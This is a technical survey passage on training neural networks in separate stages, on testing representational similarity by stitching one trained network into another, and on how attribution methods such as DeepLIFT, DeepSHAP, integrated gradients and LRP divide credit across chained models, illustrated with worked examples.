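Ordinary end-to-end training measures one loss at the output and sends the gradient back through every layer. If engineers block the gradient between stages, each stage needs its own loss. The simplest option is to attach a temporary classifier to each stage and train the two together to predict the label.

Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, built image classifiers one layer at a time. They trained each new layer, with its own classifier attached, on the output of the frozen layers before it. They then froze the new layer and discarded its classifier before adding the next. In the simplest version, the classifier averaged the activations within each quarter of the image and applied a linear layer. Eight layers trained this way reached 58.1% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly more than AlexNet's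 56.5%.

An extra layer could in principle copy its input, as in the plain networks of He and colleagues, so adding one need not increase the training loss, at least where the resolution stays the same.

Accuracy was higher with deeper temporary classifiers, reaching 65.7% with one extra convolutional layer in each classifier and 69.7% with two, although these networks also had different widths and used batch normalization. A cleaner comparison used the 11-layer network VGG-11, which reached 67.6% when trained layer by layer and 67.9% when trained end to end.

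Training a layer with a linear classifier pushes it to separate the classes immediately. With a deeper classifier, the layer only has to produce output that a small network can use to separate them, which is closer to what a layer in the middle of a chain has to do. When Belilovsky and colleagues probed their CIFAR-10 networks, the version trained with linear classifiers separated the classes faster in the first layers but levelled off below the others.

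Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, found the same trade-off with the four stages of ResNet-50. Compared with a loss that uses no labels, training each stage to predict the label made the early stages better at classifying images but the complete network worse. They attribute this to label-trained stages discarding information that later stages could have used. By the data processing inequality, no later stage can recover it.

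The loss without labels, called Barlow Twins, compares two randomly distorted copies of each image. Both copies pass through the network up to the end of the stage, and a small temporary network turns the activations into a list of numbers. Let C_ij be the correlation, over a batch of images, between number i for one copy and number j for the other. The loss is

Σᵢ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} C_ij².

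The first term is small if each number stays the same when the image is distorted. The second is small if different numbers carry different information, so minimizing it helps keep the stage from discarding too much. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

With this loss on every stage and no gradients between stages, a linear probe on the final activations reached 70.48% on ImageNet, compared with 71.57% for the same network trained end to end with Barlow Twins. To check that the last stage was not solely responsible for the accuracy, Siddiqui and colleagues also trained single stages on top of untrained ones. These networks fell further behind with more untrained stages.

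### How independent the stages are

The four stages in that experiment trained at the same time, so each later stage learned from the changing output of the stages before it. In a simpler version, training the stages together gave 68.84%, while finishing and freezing each stage before starting the next gave 67.12%. Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that batch normalization caused the gap, but letting it keep adapting in the frozen stages made almost no difference. They concluded that later stages benefit from following the earlier ones as they learn.

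The first stage matters most. Taking it from a network trained end to end and then training the other three in sequence raised accuracy from 67.12% to 70.07%. This closed two thirds of the gap to end-to-end training, even though stage 1 contains only about 1% of the convolution weights in the body of ResNet-50. Treating the first two stages as one unit helped about as much. It seems hard to learn good early features without any signal from the layers that will use them. The researchers also expect the gap to widen with more cuts, so the four-stage result doesn't carry over to sixteen separately trained blocks.

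Ni, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Incubation*, supply the missing signal with a small stand-in for the rest of the network:

1. Train a tiny network that has one layer for each planned stage.
2. Replace one of its layers with a full-size stage, freeze the other layers, and train the new stage to predict the labels. Do this separately for every stage.
3. Join the full-size stages and train the whole network for 100 more passes through the images.

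If the tiny network is m₄ ∘ m₃ ∘ m₂ ∘ m₁, the second full-size stage g₂ trains inside m₄ ∘ m₃ ∘ g₂ ∘ m₁. The full-size stages don't exchange activations or gradients before step 3, so they can train on different machines. They are compatible because each trained with frozen stages from the same tiny network.

A vision transformer with 632 million parameters reached 84.3% on ImageNet this way, compared with 81.6% when Ni and colleagues trained it end to end. Other researchers obtained 83.1% end to end by tuning the settings more carefully, which narrows the gap. The 84.3% also includes the effect of the final step, so it isn't the accuracy of separately trained stages. On CIFAR-100, a 128-layer transformer had 71.2% accuracy after a single pass of joint training and 77.2% after the full procedure, compared with 69.4% for end-to-end training. When Ni and colleagues replaced the separate training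 with more end-to-end training, followed by the same final step, the result was worse than the ordinary baseline. The separate training therefore helps, though part of its benefit may be that very deep transformers are hard to train in one piece. With end-to-end training, a 32-layer version did better than the 128-layer one.

They divided each network into stages of equal depth, without looking for natural borders. For a 256-layer transformer, four, eight and sixteen stages gave 76.7%, 77.2% and 75.0%, compared with 66.9% for end-to-end training. So if training creates the interfaces, engineers have considerable freedom in where to put them. The success of such a network doesn't imply that its borders existed in the original network.

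### Chains that come with a proof

Training blocks in order also allows proofs about their combined error. *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory* (Huang, Ash and colleagues, 2017) does this with boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Boosting usually adds up the classifiers' scores, whereas the blocks of a residual network add up activations. The paper's algorithm, BoostResNet, connects the two by training a temporary linear classifier with each block.

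Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Let o_t(x) be the score of a classifier that reads the input of block t, and let α_t be a scaling factor. The contribution of block t is the change in the scaled score,

h_t(x) = α_{t+1} o_{t+1}(x) − α_t o_t(x).

If the scaled score is 0.3 for the original input, 0.5 after one block and 0.9 after two, the contributions are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. This is a telescoping sum, in which all the intermediate scores cancel. Dividing the total by the last α gives the network's output.

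The sum comes out right for any residual network and any intermediate classifiers, even if some blocks are useless, so the proof needs a further assumption. Huang and colleagues define the edge e_t of a classifier as the average of y·o_t(x) over the training images, where y is the correct label and images that the chain still gets wrong count for more. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so a perfect classifier has an edge of 1. Their main condition is that every block achieves

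(e²_{t+1} − e²_t) / (1 − e²_t) ≥ γ²

for some fixed γ greater than zero. As the edge approaches 1, smaller improvements are enough. Going from 0.6 to 0.65 counts as much as going from 0.95 to 0.955, since both give a ratio of about 0.098. If all blocks meet this condition, and a technical one about how successive classifiers' errors are related, the training error falls exponentially with the number of blocks.

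Huang and colleagues report that the condition holds in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find blocks that meet it. Belilovsky and colleagues list BoostResNet at 82.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the 88.3% of their own simplest network. BoostResNet also trains every block to improve the label prediction immediately, which was a poor objective for early stages in the ResNet-50 experiments.

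Chen and Ewald (2025), in *Interpretable Global Minima of Deep ReLU Neural Networks on Sequentially Separable Data*, skip training altogether and write down the weights of a classifier with zero loss. To see what a layer σ(Wx + b) does, they undo its linear part afterwards, which gives a map from the input space to itself:

τ(x) = W⁺(σ(Wx + b) − b).

Here σ is the ReLU and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which substitutes for an inverse when W has none. In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = −3, τ(x) is the larger of x and 3, so points below 3 collapse onto 3 and the rest stay where they are. In more dimensions, Chen and Ewald choose the weights so that points inside one cone stay fixed while those inside the opposite cone collapse onto the shared tip.

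The layers can then take the classes in turn, each collapsing one class to a point and leaving the others unchanged. A final linear layer turns the points into labels. This works if the data are sequentially linearly separable, which means that the classes can be ordered so that a flat boundary separates each class from all later classes and from the points that replaced the earlier ones. For Q classes, the network has Q + 1 layers. In the best case, Q(M + 2) numbers describe it, where M is the number of input values, so ten classes of 784-pixel images would need only 7,860.

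We can state each layer's job in this network in one sentence, which is rarely possible for a trained network. But photographs of cats and dogs don't form such tidy groups of pixel values, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 1,001 layers. The construction proves that zero-loss networks of this kind exist for suitable data, but it doesn't prove that training would find them.

The same caution applies to the trained chains. They perform well because their designers forced them to be chains, and end-to-end training does not impose this structure. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the first stage of the separately trained network already responded much more similarly to two distorted copies of an image than the corresponding stage of the end-to-end network did.

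The experiment with a borrowed first stage comes closer to testing an ordinary network, because that stage was trained end to end and still worked with three stages that had no part in its training. However, the three new stages could adapt to its output, so a harder test would freeze both the first stage and the later ones.

### Stitching two trained networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to study whether two networks capture the same visual information. In one of their results, some early layers of a network trained on pictures of places turned out to be compatible with AlexNet. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed the idea into a general method:

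1. Cut two trained networks, usually at the same depth. Keep the front of one (the sender) and the back of the other (the receiver), and freeze both.
2. Put a small stitching layer s between them, so that the new network is receiver ∘ s ∘ sender.
3. Train only s, using labelled images.
4. Measure the test error and subtract the error of the complete network from which the receiver came. The difference is the stitching penalty.

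In convolutional networks, s is a 1×1 convolution, which computes weighted sums of the sender's channels separately at each position, so it can reorder, rescale and mix channels but can't combine neighbouring positions. After stage 2 of ResNet-50, s has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, about a fifth as many as the stage itself. After stage 4, it has 4.2 million.

Without a stitching layer, a difference in channel order alone would make the test fail. Retraining the whole receiver makes the test too easy to pass. Bansal and colleagues found that it can hide the difference between a trained sender and a random one.

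In "Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak joined the early layers of one ResNet-18 to the later layers of another. Both had learned CIFAR-10, but from different random starting weights. Stitching them lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at any depth. For ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with and without labels, the loss was at most about 5 points. Early layers from a network trained on more data could even improve a weaker network when they replaced its own. The researchers see this as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

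Linear CKA, the similarity measure mentioned earlier, gave much less consistent results for the same kinds of comparison. One reason is that CKA takes all activations into account, while stitching only measures whether the sender provides information the receiver can use. If we add 1,000 channels of random noise to a sender, its CKA similarity to other networks falls, but a stitching layer can ignore the new channels.

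A powerful enough stitching layer could solve the task by itself. To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues also tested untrained senders and found high penalties, especially at later layers. The sender therefore has to contribute something, but that may not have to be what the receiver normally gets.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found reason to doubt that it does. In small ResNets, they could connect a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver and still get high accuracy. If layers at different depths do different work, the receiver's early layers should not be able to use late-layer features in place of simple ones. They suspect that stitching layers produce some other input that happens to lead to the right answers.

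### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this suspicion by controlling which information each network used. They gave each digit class in MNIST its own background colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify the class. They trained one ResNet-18 on digits with random background colours, so it relied on shape, and another to name the colour and ignore the digit. They then stitched the colour network into the shape network at five different positions. At every position, the stitched network classified the coloured digits more accurately than the intact shape network did.

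The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues trained a sender and the stitching layer on plain coloured images with no digits. The receiver had been trained only on greyscale digits, but the stitched network still classified the colours with 100% accuracy.

They then removed the sender. For each of ten classes, they picked a random list of numbers, made 6,000 noisy copies, and fed these into the stitching layer as if they were activations. This worked too. They think stitching succeeds largely because the sender's activations form a separate cluster for each class, whatever the clusters are based on. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the clusters overlap. The control with untrained senders would not reveal this problem, because an untrained network doesn't sort images into such clusters.

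Further experiments used ResNet-50s. One involved a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer predicts the class, so a network has to rely on shape. Another used a network that identifies ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs.

| Position of the stitching layer | ImageNet into shape-based | Shape-based into ImageNet | ImageNet into birdsong | Clustered noise into ImageNet |
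|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 58.4% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 11.2% | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 17.6% | 25.0% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 30.3% | 46.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 70.4% | 45.5% | 75.6% | 100% |
| 6 (before the final layer) | 74.3% | 49.2% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Intact receiver, for comparison | 60.2% | 76.1% | 78.0% | 76.1% |

Each stitched network classifies the kind of input that the sender takes. In the third column, for example, it uses the back of the birdsong network to recognize ten ImageNet classes.

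The last position is much weaker evidence than the others, because only the receiver's final, linear layer remains there. If that layer's matrix is V and the stitching layer's is S, the scores for a sender activation h are VSh. As long as the rows of V are linearly independent, we can choose S to make VS any matrix we like. Stitching here is therefore equivalent to training a linear probe on the sender, and the receiver contributes nothing. The birdsong network beats its comparison value only at this position, so we can learn little from that result about what it has in common with an ImageNet classifier. The noise experiment is harder to dismiss, because it already works at the third position, where the receiver still has many nonlinear layers.

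Failures can be equally uninformative. The shape-based network classifies only 56.2% of images correctly on its own task, so it could hardly provide activations good enough for 76.1% accuracy. In other cases, training may not find a suitable stitching layer even if one exists. Smith and colleagues used the same learning rate for all the ResNet-50 experiments and stopped after 20 passes through the data.

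The most direct evidence about whether stitching preserves meaning comes from stitching a network to itself. Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier, rejoined it with a stitching layer, and trained that layer on shifted labels, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked well in the later layers. The stitching layer turned the first half's activations for a 7 into activations that the second half classified as an 8, although the second half had classified the original activations as a 7 before the cut. A successful stitch therefore shows that one set of activations can be translated into another that produces the desired answers, even if the translation changes what the activations represent.

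The claim that good networks learn similar features may still be true. Bansal and colleagues mostly compared networks trained on the same kind of images, and such networks may well rely on similar information, whereas most of the later experiments gave the stitching layer a task the receiver had never learned. But the first experiment with coloured digits followed their procedure closely, and its results still didn't distinguish a network that uses colour from one that uses shape. A low penalty alone therefore doesn't show that two networks rely on similar information.

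Part of the problem is how the stitching layer is trained. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training it on the final answers is too loose, because the layer can exploit quirks in the receiver. Training it to reproduce the receiver's usual activations at the cut is too strict, since some differences there don't affect later layers. As a compromise, the paper proposes matching the receiver's activations at every layer from the cut to the one before the output. Raptor similarly had to match its teacher at every depth.

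A stitch can also seem more successful than it is if the possible cues always occur together in the test images. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the misleading successes to standard stitching ignoring invariances, the changes in an input that leave a network's response the same. The shape network is largely invariant to background colour and the colour network to the digit, but tests on the coloured digits can't show this because colour and digit always change together. A picture of a 7 on the background colour that belongs to 0 would separate the two cues. The intact shape network should classify it as 7, while the stitched network should classify it as 0 if it relies on colour.

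## How credit for a decision passes through a chain of models

An analyst who has explained each stage of a chain separately still has to combine the explanations. Each explanation divides the change in a stage's output among that stage's inputs, and the combined explanation should divide credit for the final decision among the pixels. Most methods give the correct total credit but differ in how they divide it, and for some methods the result depends on where the analyst split the network into stages.

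A chain small enough to work out by hand makes the differences visible. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1. The first model turns them into two numbers,

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and v = x₁,

and the second computes y = ReLU(u + v − 1). The input to explain is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0).

| x₁ | x₂ | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
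| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output rises from 0 to 1, so there is one unit of credit to divide. Both inputs are necessary for the rise, but x₁ acts through both u and v, while x₂ acts only through u.

### Joining explanations at the interface

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which tracks how far each activation moves from its value at the baseline. They write Δx for the change in x. If x gets credit C for a change in some later activation, its multiplier is C/Δx, the credit per unit of change. In a weighted sum, an input's multiplier is its weight. At a nonlinearity with a single input, such as a ReLU, the multiplier is the change in the output divided by the change in the input, which they call the Rescale rule. To get from an input x to the output y, DeepLIFT multiplies along each route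 and adds up the routes:

m(x→y) = Σⱼ m(x→zⱼ) · m(zⱼ→y),

where the zⱼ are the activations at an interface in between. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the method, puts the same rule in terms of inheritance. A neuron inherits credit from each neuron it feeds, in proportion to its part in that neuron's change.

In the example, the sum inside the first ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while u rises from 0 to 1, so this ReLU has a multiplier of 1/2. The second ReLU has the same multiplier. The route from x₁ through u contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the route through v contributes 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, so x₁ gets a credit of 3/4. The only route from x₂ goes through u, so x₂ gets a credit of 1/4.

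*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with each nonlinearity's slope replaced by its change in output divided by its change in input. This ratio helps when a function has flattened out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit. Measured from a baseline of 0, the ratio is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives the full credit of 1.

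If the last layer of a network is linear, DeepLIFT's heatmap for a class is a weighted sum of the heatmaps for the individual activations that enter the layer. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses this to produce heatmaps for a chosen subset of those activations, which it treats as concepts.

### The generalized rescale rule

DeepLIFT's rules only cover the layers of a neural network. Chen and colleagues extended them to chains that also contain other kinds of models, such as decision trees, and called the method DeepSHAP. They start from Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory. We switch the inputs from their baseline to their actual values one at a time and record how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is switched, taken over all possible orders.

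Let the chain be h_k ∘ … ∘ h₁, and let Δᵢ be the list of changes in the outputs of model i between the baseline and the input. For each model, the analyst computes a table φ(hᵢ) with a row for every input and a column for every output. Each entry is the credit that the input gets for the change in that output. The rule then works backwards from the last model:

ψₖ = φ(hₖ), and ψᵢ = φ(hᵢ) (ψᵢ₊₁ ⊘ Δᵢ).

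The list ψᵢ contains the credit each input of model i gets for the final output. The symbol ⊘ means dividing element by element, with the result set to 0 wherever the divisor is 0. The division turns the credit of each number at the interface into credit per unit of change, which the table passes back to the inputs.

For the second model in the example, u and v each get 1/2, because whichever of them switches last produces the whole change. Both changed by 1, so the division leaves these values unchanged. In the first model, x₁ and x₂ each get 1/2 for u, and x₁ gets 1 for v. So x₁ receives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, and x₂ receives 1/4, the same as with DeepLIFT.

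The credits add up to the correct total because each column of φ(hᵢ) sums to the change in the corresponding output, which cancels the division by that same change. If every model in the chain is linear, the result also equals the Shapley values of the whole chain; otherwise, it only approximates them.

The Rescale rule can be inexact even for one layer. For example, the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives all the credit to x₂, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel. Chen and colleagues show that it separates the inputs that push the sum up from those that push it down, and computes exact Shapley values for these two groups. In the min example, this gives the equal split. In the worked example, it gives the same credit as the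 Rescale rule, because every input pushes the sum up.

### What the joined explanations are good for

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used DeepSHAP to explain a chain of two models that recognizes handwritten zeros with 99.8% accuracy. A convolutional network extracts features, and a set of decision trees classifies them. They compared DeepSHAP with KernelSHAP, LIME and IME, which rerun the whole chain on altered inputs without using its internal structure. DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than these methods when each was allowed 100,000 samples. The researchers then hid the 10% of pixels to which each method gave the most positive or most negative credit. Hiding DeepSHAP's pixels changed the prediction more than hiding those chosen by KernelSHAP or LIME, and about as much as hiding those chosen by IME.

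The method can also work across organizations. In the simulation described earlier, the bank can tell the suppliers of the fraud and credit scores how much each score contributed to a decision. Each supplier passes this amount back through its own model and returns the result. No one has to reveal a model, but they do have to agree on the baselines.

An analyst can explain errors instead of predictions by adding the loss function as the last model in the chain. Chen and colleagues tried this on a model that uses health survey data to predict deaths. In part of the test data, they recorded body weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Explanations of the predictions hardly showed the mistake. Explanations of the loss made it obvious for people who had died, but it was still hard to see in the explanations for survivors.

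The choice of baseline strongly affects all of these results. If the baseline is all black, a black pixel doesn't differ from it and gets no credit, even if the pixel belongs to a black horse. Chen and colleagues averaged the credit over 1,000 baselines drawn from the training images, and dark pixels then received a substantial share. When they compared a 74-year-old man in another health survey with the general population, his age and sex mattered greatly for his predicted risk of death. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his physical activity mattered much more.

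These experiments show that the rule is fast and that its results are useful. But each experiment used a fixed chain, so they don't show whether dividing the network differently would have changed the explanation.

### A combination that never occurs

In the worked example, the Shapley values of the whole function are 1/2 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. If x₁ switches first, y stays at 0 until x₂ switches, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets all the credit. DeepLIFT matches the exact Shapley values for each of the two models separately, so the difference between (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 1/4) must come from joining them.

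At the cut, the joined method considers the two orders in which u and v can switch:

- If v switches first, u produces the change in y. Its credit goes to x₁ and x₂ in equal parts.
- If u switches first, v produces the change in y. Its credit goes entirely to x₁.

The average is 3/4 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. But switching u first means evaluating the second model at u = 1 and v = 0, which is not in the table above. The first model never produces this combination, because if v is 0, then x₁ is 0, and u = ReLU(x₂ − 1) is also 0. The additional quarter for x₁ comes from this interface state, which the joined method includes because it switches u and v independently even though the first model links them.

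Leaving out the impossible order would give (1/2, 1/2) here, but this isn't practical for a real network. Stage 3 of ResNet-50 outputs 200,704 numbers that all depend on the same pixels, and nobody can list which combinations an image can produce.

How a function is divided into models affects how much credit each input receives. For inputs between 0 and 1, the single layer ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) computes the same outputs as the two models together. When both inputs go from 0 to 1, the sum inside the ReLU rises from −2 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/3, and DeepLIFT gives x₁ 2/3 and x₂ 1/3. Sundararajan and colleagues object to such differences because they violate implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions.

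They say the violation occurs because the chain rule, which is exact for slopes, fails in general for ratios of changes. The rule does hold when the interface is a single number, because Δy/Δu × Δu/Δx always equals Δy/Δx. It breaks down when the interface has two or more numbers, as nearly every interface in an image classifier does, because the change in y must then be divided among several causes.

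The generalized rescale rule can also be sensitive to how we describe an interface. Suppose the first model outputs u and w = v − u instead of u and v, and the second computes ReLU(2u + w − 1). The cut is in the same place and no information is lost. But w is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so all the credit goes to u and is then split equally between x₁ and x₂. This changes the answer from (3/4, 1/4) to (1/2, 1/2). DeepLIFT still gives (3/4, 1/4), because it keeps a multiplier for w even though w didn't change.

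### Following the path through the cut

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, moves along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice, this means computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The shares add up to the total change for the same reason that adding up a car's speed over time gives the distance travelled.

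In the example, the line consists of the points (α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 until α = 2/3. Over the final third of the line, it equals 2x₁ + x₂ − 2, with a slope of 2 in x₁ and 1 in x₂. So x₁ gets 2/3 and x₂ gets 1/3.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, worked out how much of this credit flows through each hidden neuron. They call the amount the neuron's conductance. At every point of the line, the chain rule splits the slope exactly into routes through the interface:

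∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂f/∂zⱼ · ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ.

The conductance of neuron j for input i is the integral of its term in this sum, multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the example, three routes each carry 1/3: from x₁ through u, from x₁ through v, and from x₂ through u. Adding up the routes for each input again gives 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂. This works at every cut, because it only rearranges the terms of an exact sum. The answer's dependence on the cut therefore comes from explaining each model separately and joining the results, not from the cut itself.

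Conductance also gives the hidden neurons different shares, 2/3 for u and 1/3 for v, whereas DeepLIFT gave them 1/2 each. A result proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) explains the difference. Conductance equals integrated gradients computed at the interface, along the path that the activations trace as the input moves along its straight line. In the example, v rises steadily, while u stays at 0 for the first half and then climbs to 1, so the path never passes through the impossible combination of u = 1 and v = 0.

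Using integrated gradients for each model isn't enough to avoid the problem. If we draw a new straight line at the interface, from u = v = 0 to u = v = 1, u and v each get a credit of 1/2, and joining the two explanations again gives (3/4, 1/4). Chen and colleagues say their rule can join explanations from any complete method, including integrated gradients. The joined explanation then depends on where we cut the chain, although integrated gradients for the whole chain does not.

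Conductance also requires access to the whole chain, because it follows the same path through every model. In the bank example, the three companies would have to exchange activations and gradients at every point on the path, instead of a single set of credits.

Independence from the cut doesn't single out one correct answer, because the Shapley values of the whole function are also independent of it, yet they give x₁ 1/2 instead of 2/3. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path that treats interchangeable inputs equally, but this doesn't rule out Shapley values, which average over many paths. For min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these two results somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients takes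 less computation, because Shapley values require switching the inputs in many orders, and a single order for the pixels of a 100×100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network.

### Conductance in trained networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier from the Inception family, in layers with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they removed the filters with the highest conductance until the predicted class changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and more than ten for only three images. An earlier measure called internal influence adds up a neuron's gradients without accounting for how much its activation changes. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five of the 100 images.

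Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared each measure with how much the class score dropped when they removed one filter at a time. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for the filter's activation multiplied by its gradient, which is much easier to compute. They say this test artificially favours the simpler measure, because removing one filter is close to measuring a gradient. In another test, they trained classifiers on only the five filters that each measure ranked highest for a set of classes. Accuracy was 69% with the filters chosen by conductance and 57% with those chosen by the simpler measure. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 88% and 84%.

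Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared conductance with DeepLIFT on a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons that had changed the most to their baseline activations and checked how well the neurons' total credit predicted the effect on the output. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 256 for conductance and 146 for DeepLIFT. With the Rescale rule alone, DeepLIFT's error was 255, so its advantage came from the RevealCancel rule. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, while conductance took 564 seconds with ten points per line.

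The comparison may favour DeepLIFT because resetting some neurons while leaving the others alone can create activations that no image would produce, as the worked example shows. A method that treats the neurons as independent is well suited to predicting the effects of such resets, but this isn't the same as explaining what happens for real images.

### Relevance propagation and its Taylor justification

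Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output score itself as the credit to be divided and has no explicit baseline. Each neuron j passes its relevance Rⱼ back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

The versions of LRP differ in how they define the contribution zᵢⱼ. The simplest multiplies the activation by the weight. If it also counts the constants as contributors, then in the example x₁ gets 2, x₂ gets 1 and the two constants get −1 each. For networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, this version gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. A popular alternative, the z⁺ rule, ignores constants and all negative contributions. It gives 3/4 to x₁ and 1/4 to x₂.

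Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a principle behind such rules. They call a heatmap conservative if its values add up to the output, and consistent if the values are also never negative. But they point out that these requirements allow useless heatmaps, such as ones that always spread the output evenly over all pixels or always give all of it to the first pixel.

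The additional principle is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slopes there. The expansion is taken at a root point x̃, an image close to x for which the score is zero, such as the same photograph with the building blurred out. Pixel p then gets ∂f/∂xₚ(x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ), the slope at the root multiplied by the pixel's difference from its value there. The root point is also a baseline, but it is different for every image. In the example, the nearest root is (0.6, 0.8). Using the slopes of 2 and 1 on the active side of the ReLU, x₁ gets 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and x₂ gets 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

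Finding the nearest root of a deep network is slow and sometimes impossible, and the expansion is inaccurate if the function curves between the root and the image. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand each neuron separately and pass the results back, which leads to rules similar to those of LRP. In the example, the last neuron has its nearest root at u = v = 1/2, so u and v get 1/2 each. If we repeat this for u and v, treating their relevance as proportional to their values, x₁ gets 3/4 and x₂ gets 1/4.

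| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the whole function | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients, with or without a cut | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values or DeepLIFT multipliers joined at the cut | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| z⁺ rule, or one Taylor expansion per neuron | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| One Taylor expansion of the whole function | 4/5 | 1/5 |

Taylor expansion, like Shapley values, gives different attributions when applied to a whole network than when applied to its parts, so justifying the method for each neuron doesn't justify it for the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the baseline or a modified backpropagation rule. For methods that explain parts of a network separately and then combine the explanations, where to divide the network is another such choice.

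### Why long chains can lose the later layers

With only two models in the chain, the disagreement is about how much credit each input deserves. In a deep network, some methods fail in a more basic way, because the later layers stop influencing the heatmap. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced this to the matrix multiplication in the z⁺ rule. At each layer, the rule multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix with no negative entries, so the heatmap is the product of all these matrices applied to the relevance at the output.

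Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron in the same position one layer back and 30% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts as (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" as (0, 1). After one layer, they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). After five layers they are about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), and after ten they agree to three decimal places. Each explanation still sums to 1, so checking that the method conserves relevance wouldn't reveal that the two have become almost identical.

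Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one as the number of factors grows. The theorem assumes that the matrices themselves approach a limit, and that this limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. A rank-one matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are lists of numbers. Multiplying it by any list r gives c times the single number γᵀr, so the later layers can change only the scale or sign of the pattern c. Heatmaps are usually rescaled before anyone looks at them, which removes the differences in scale.

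Real networks have finitely many layers, so the researchers measured how close such networks come to this limit. They passed two random vectors back through the network in place of the output relevance and calculated the cosine similarity between the results. It was at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backpropagation methods they tested on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images. For the z⁺ rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. On VGG-16, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for a photograph of both animals.

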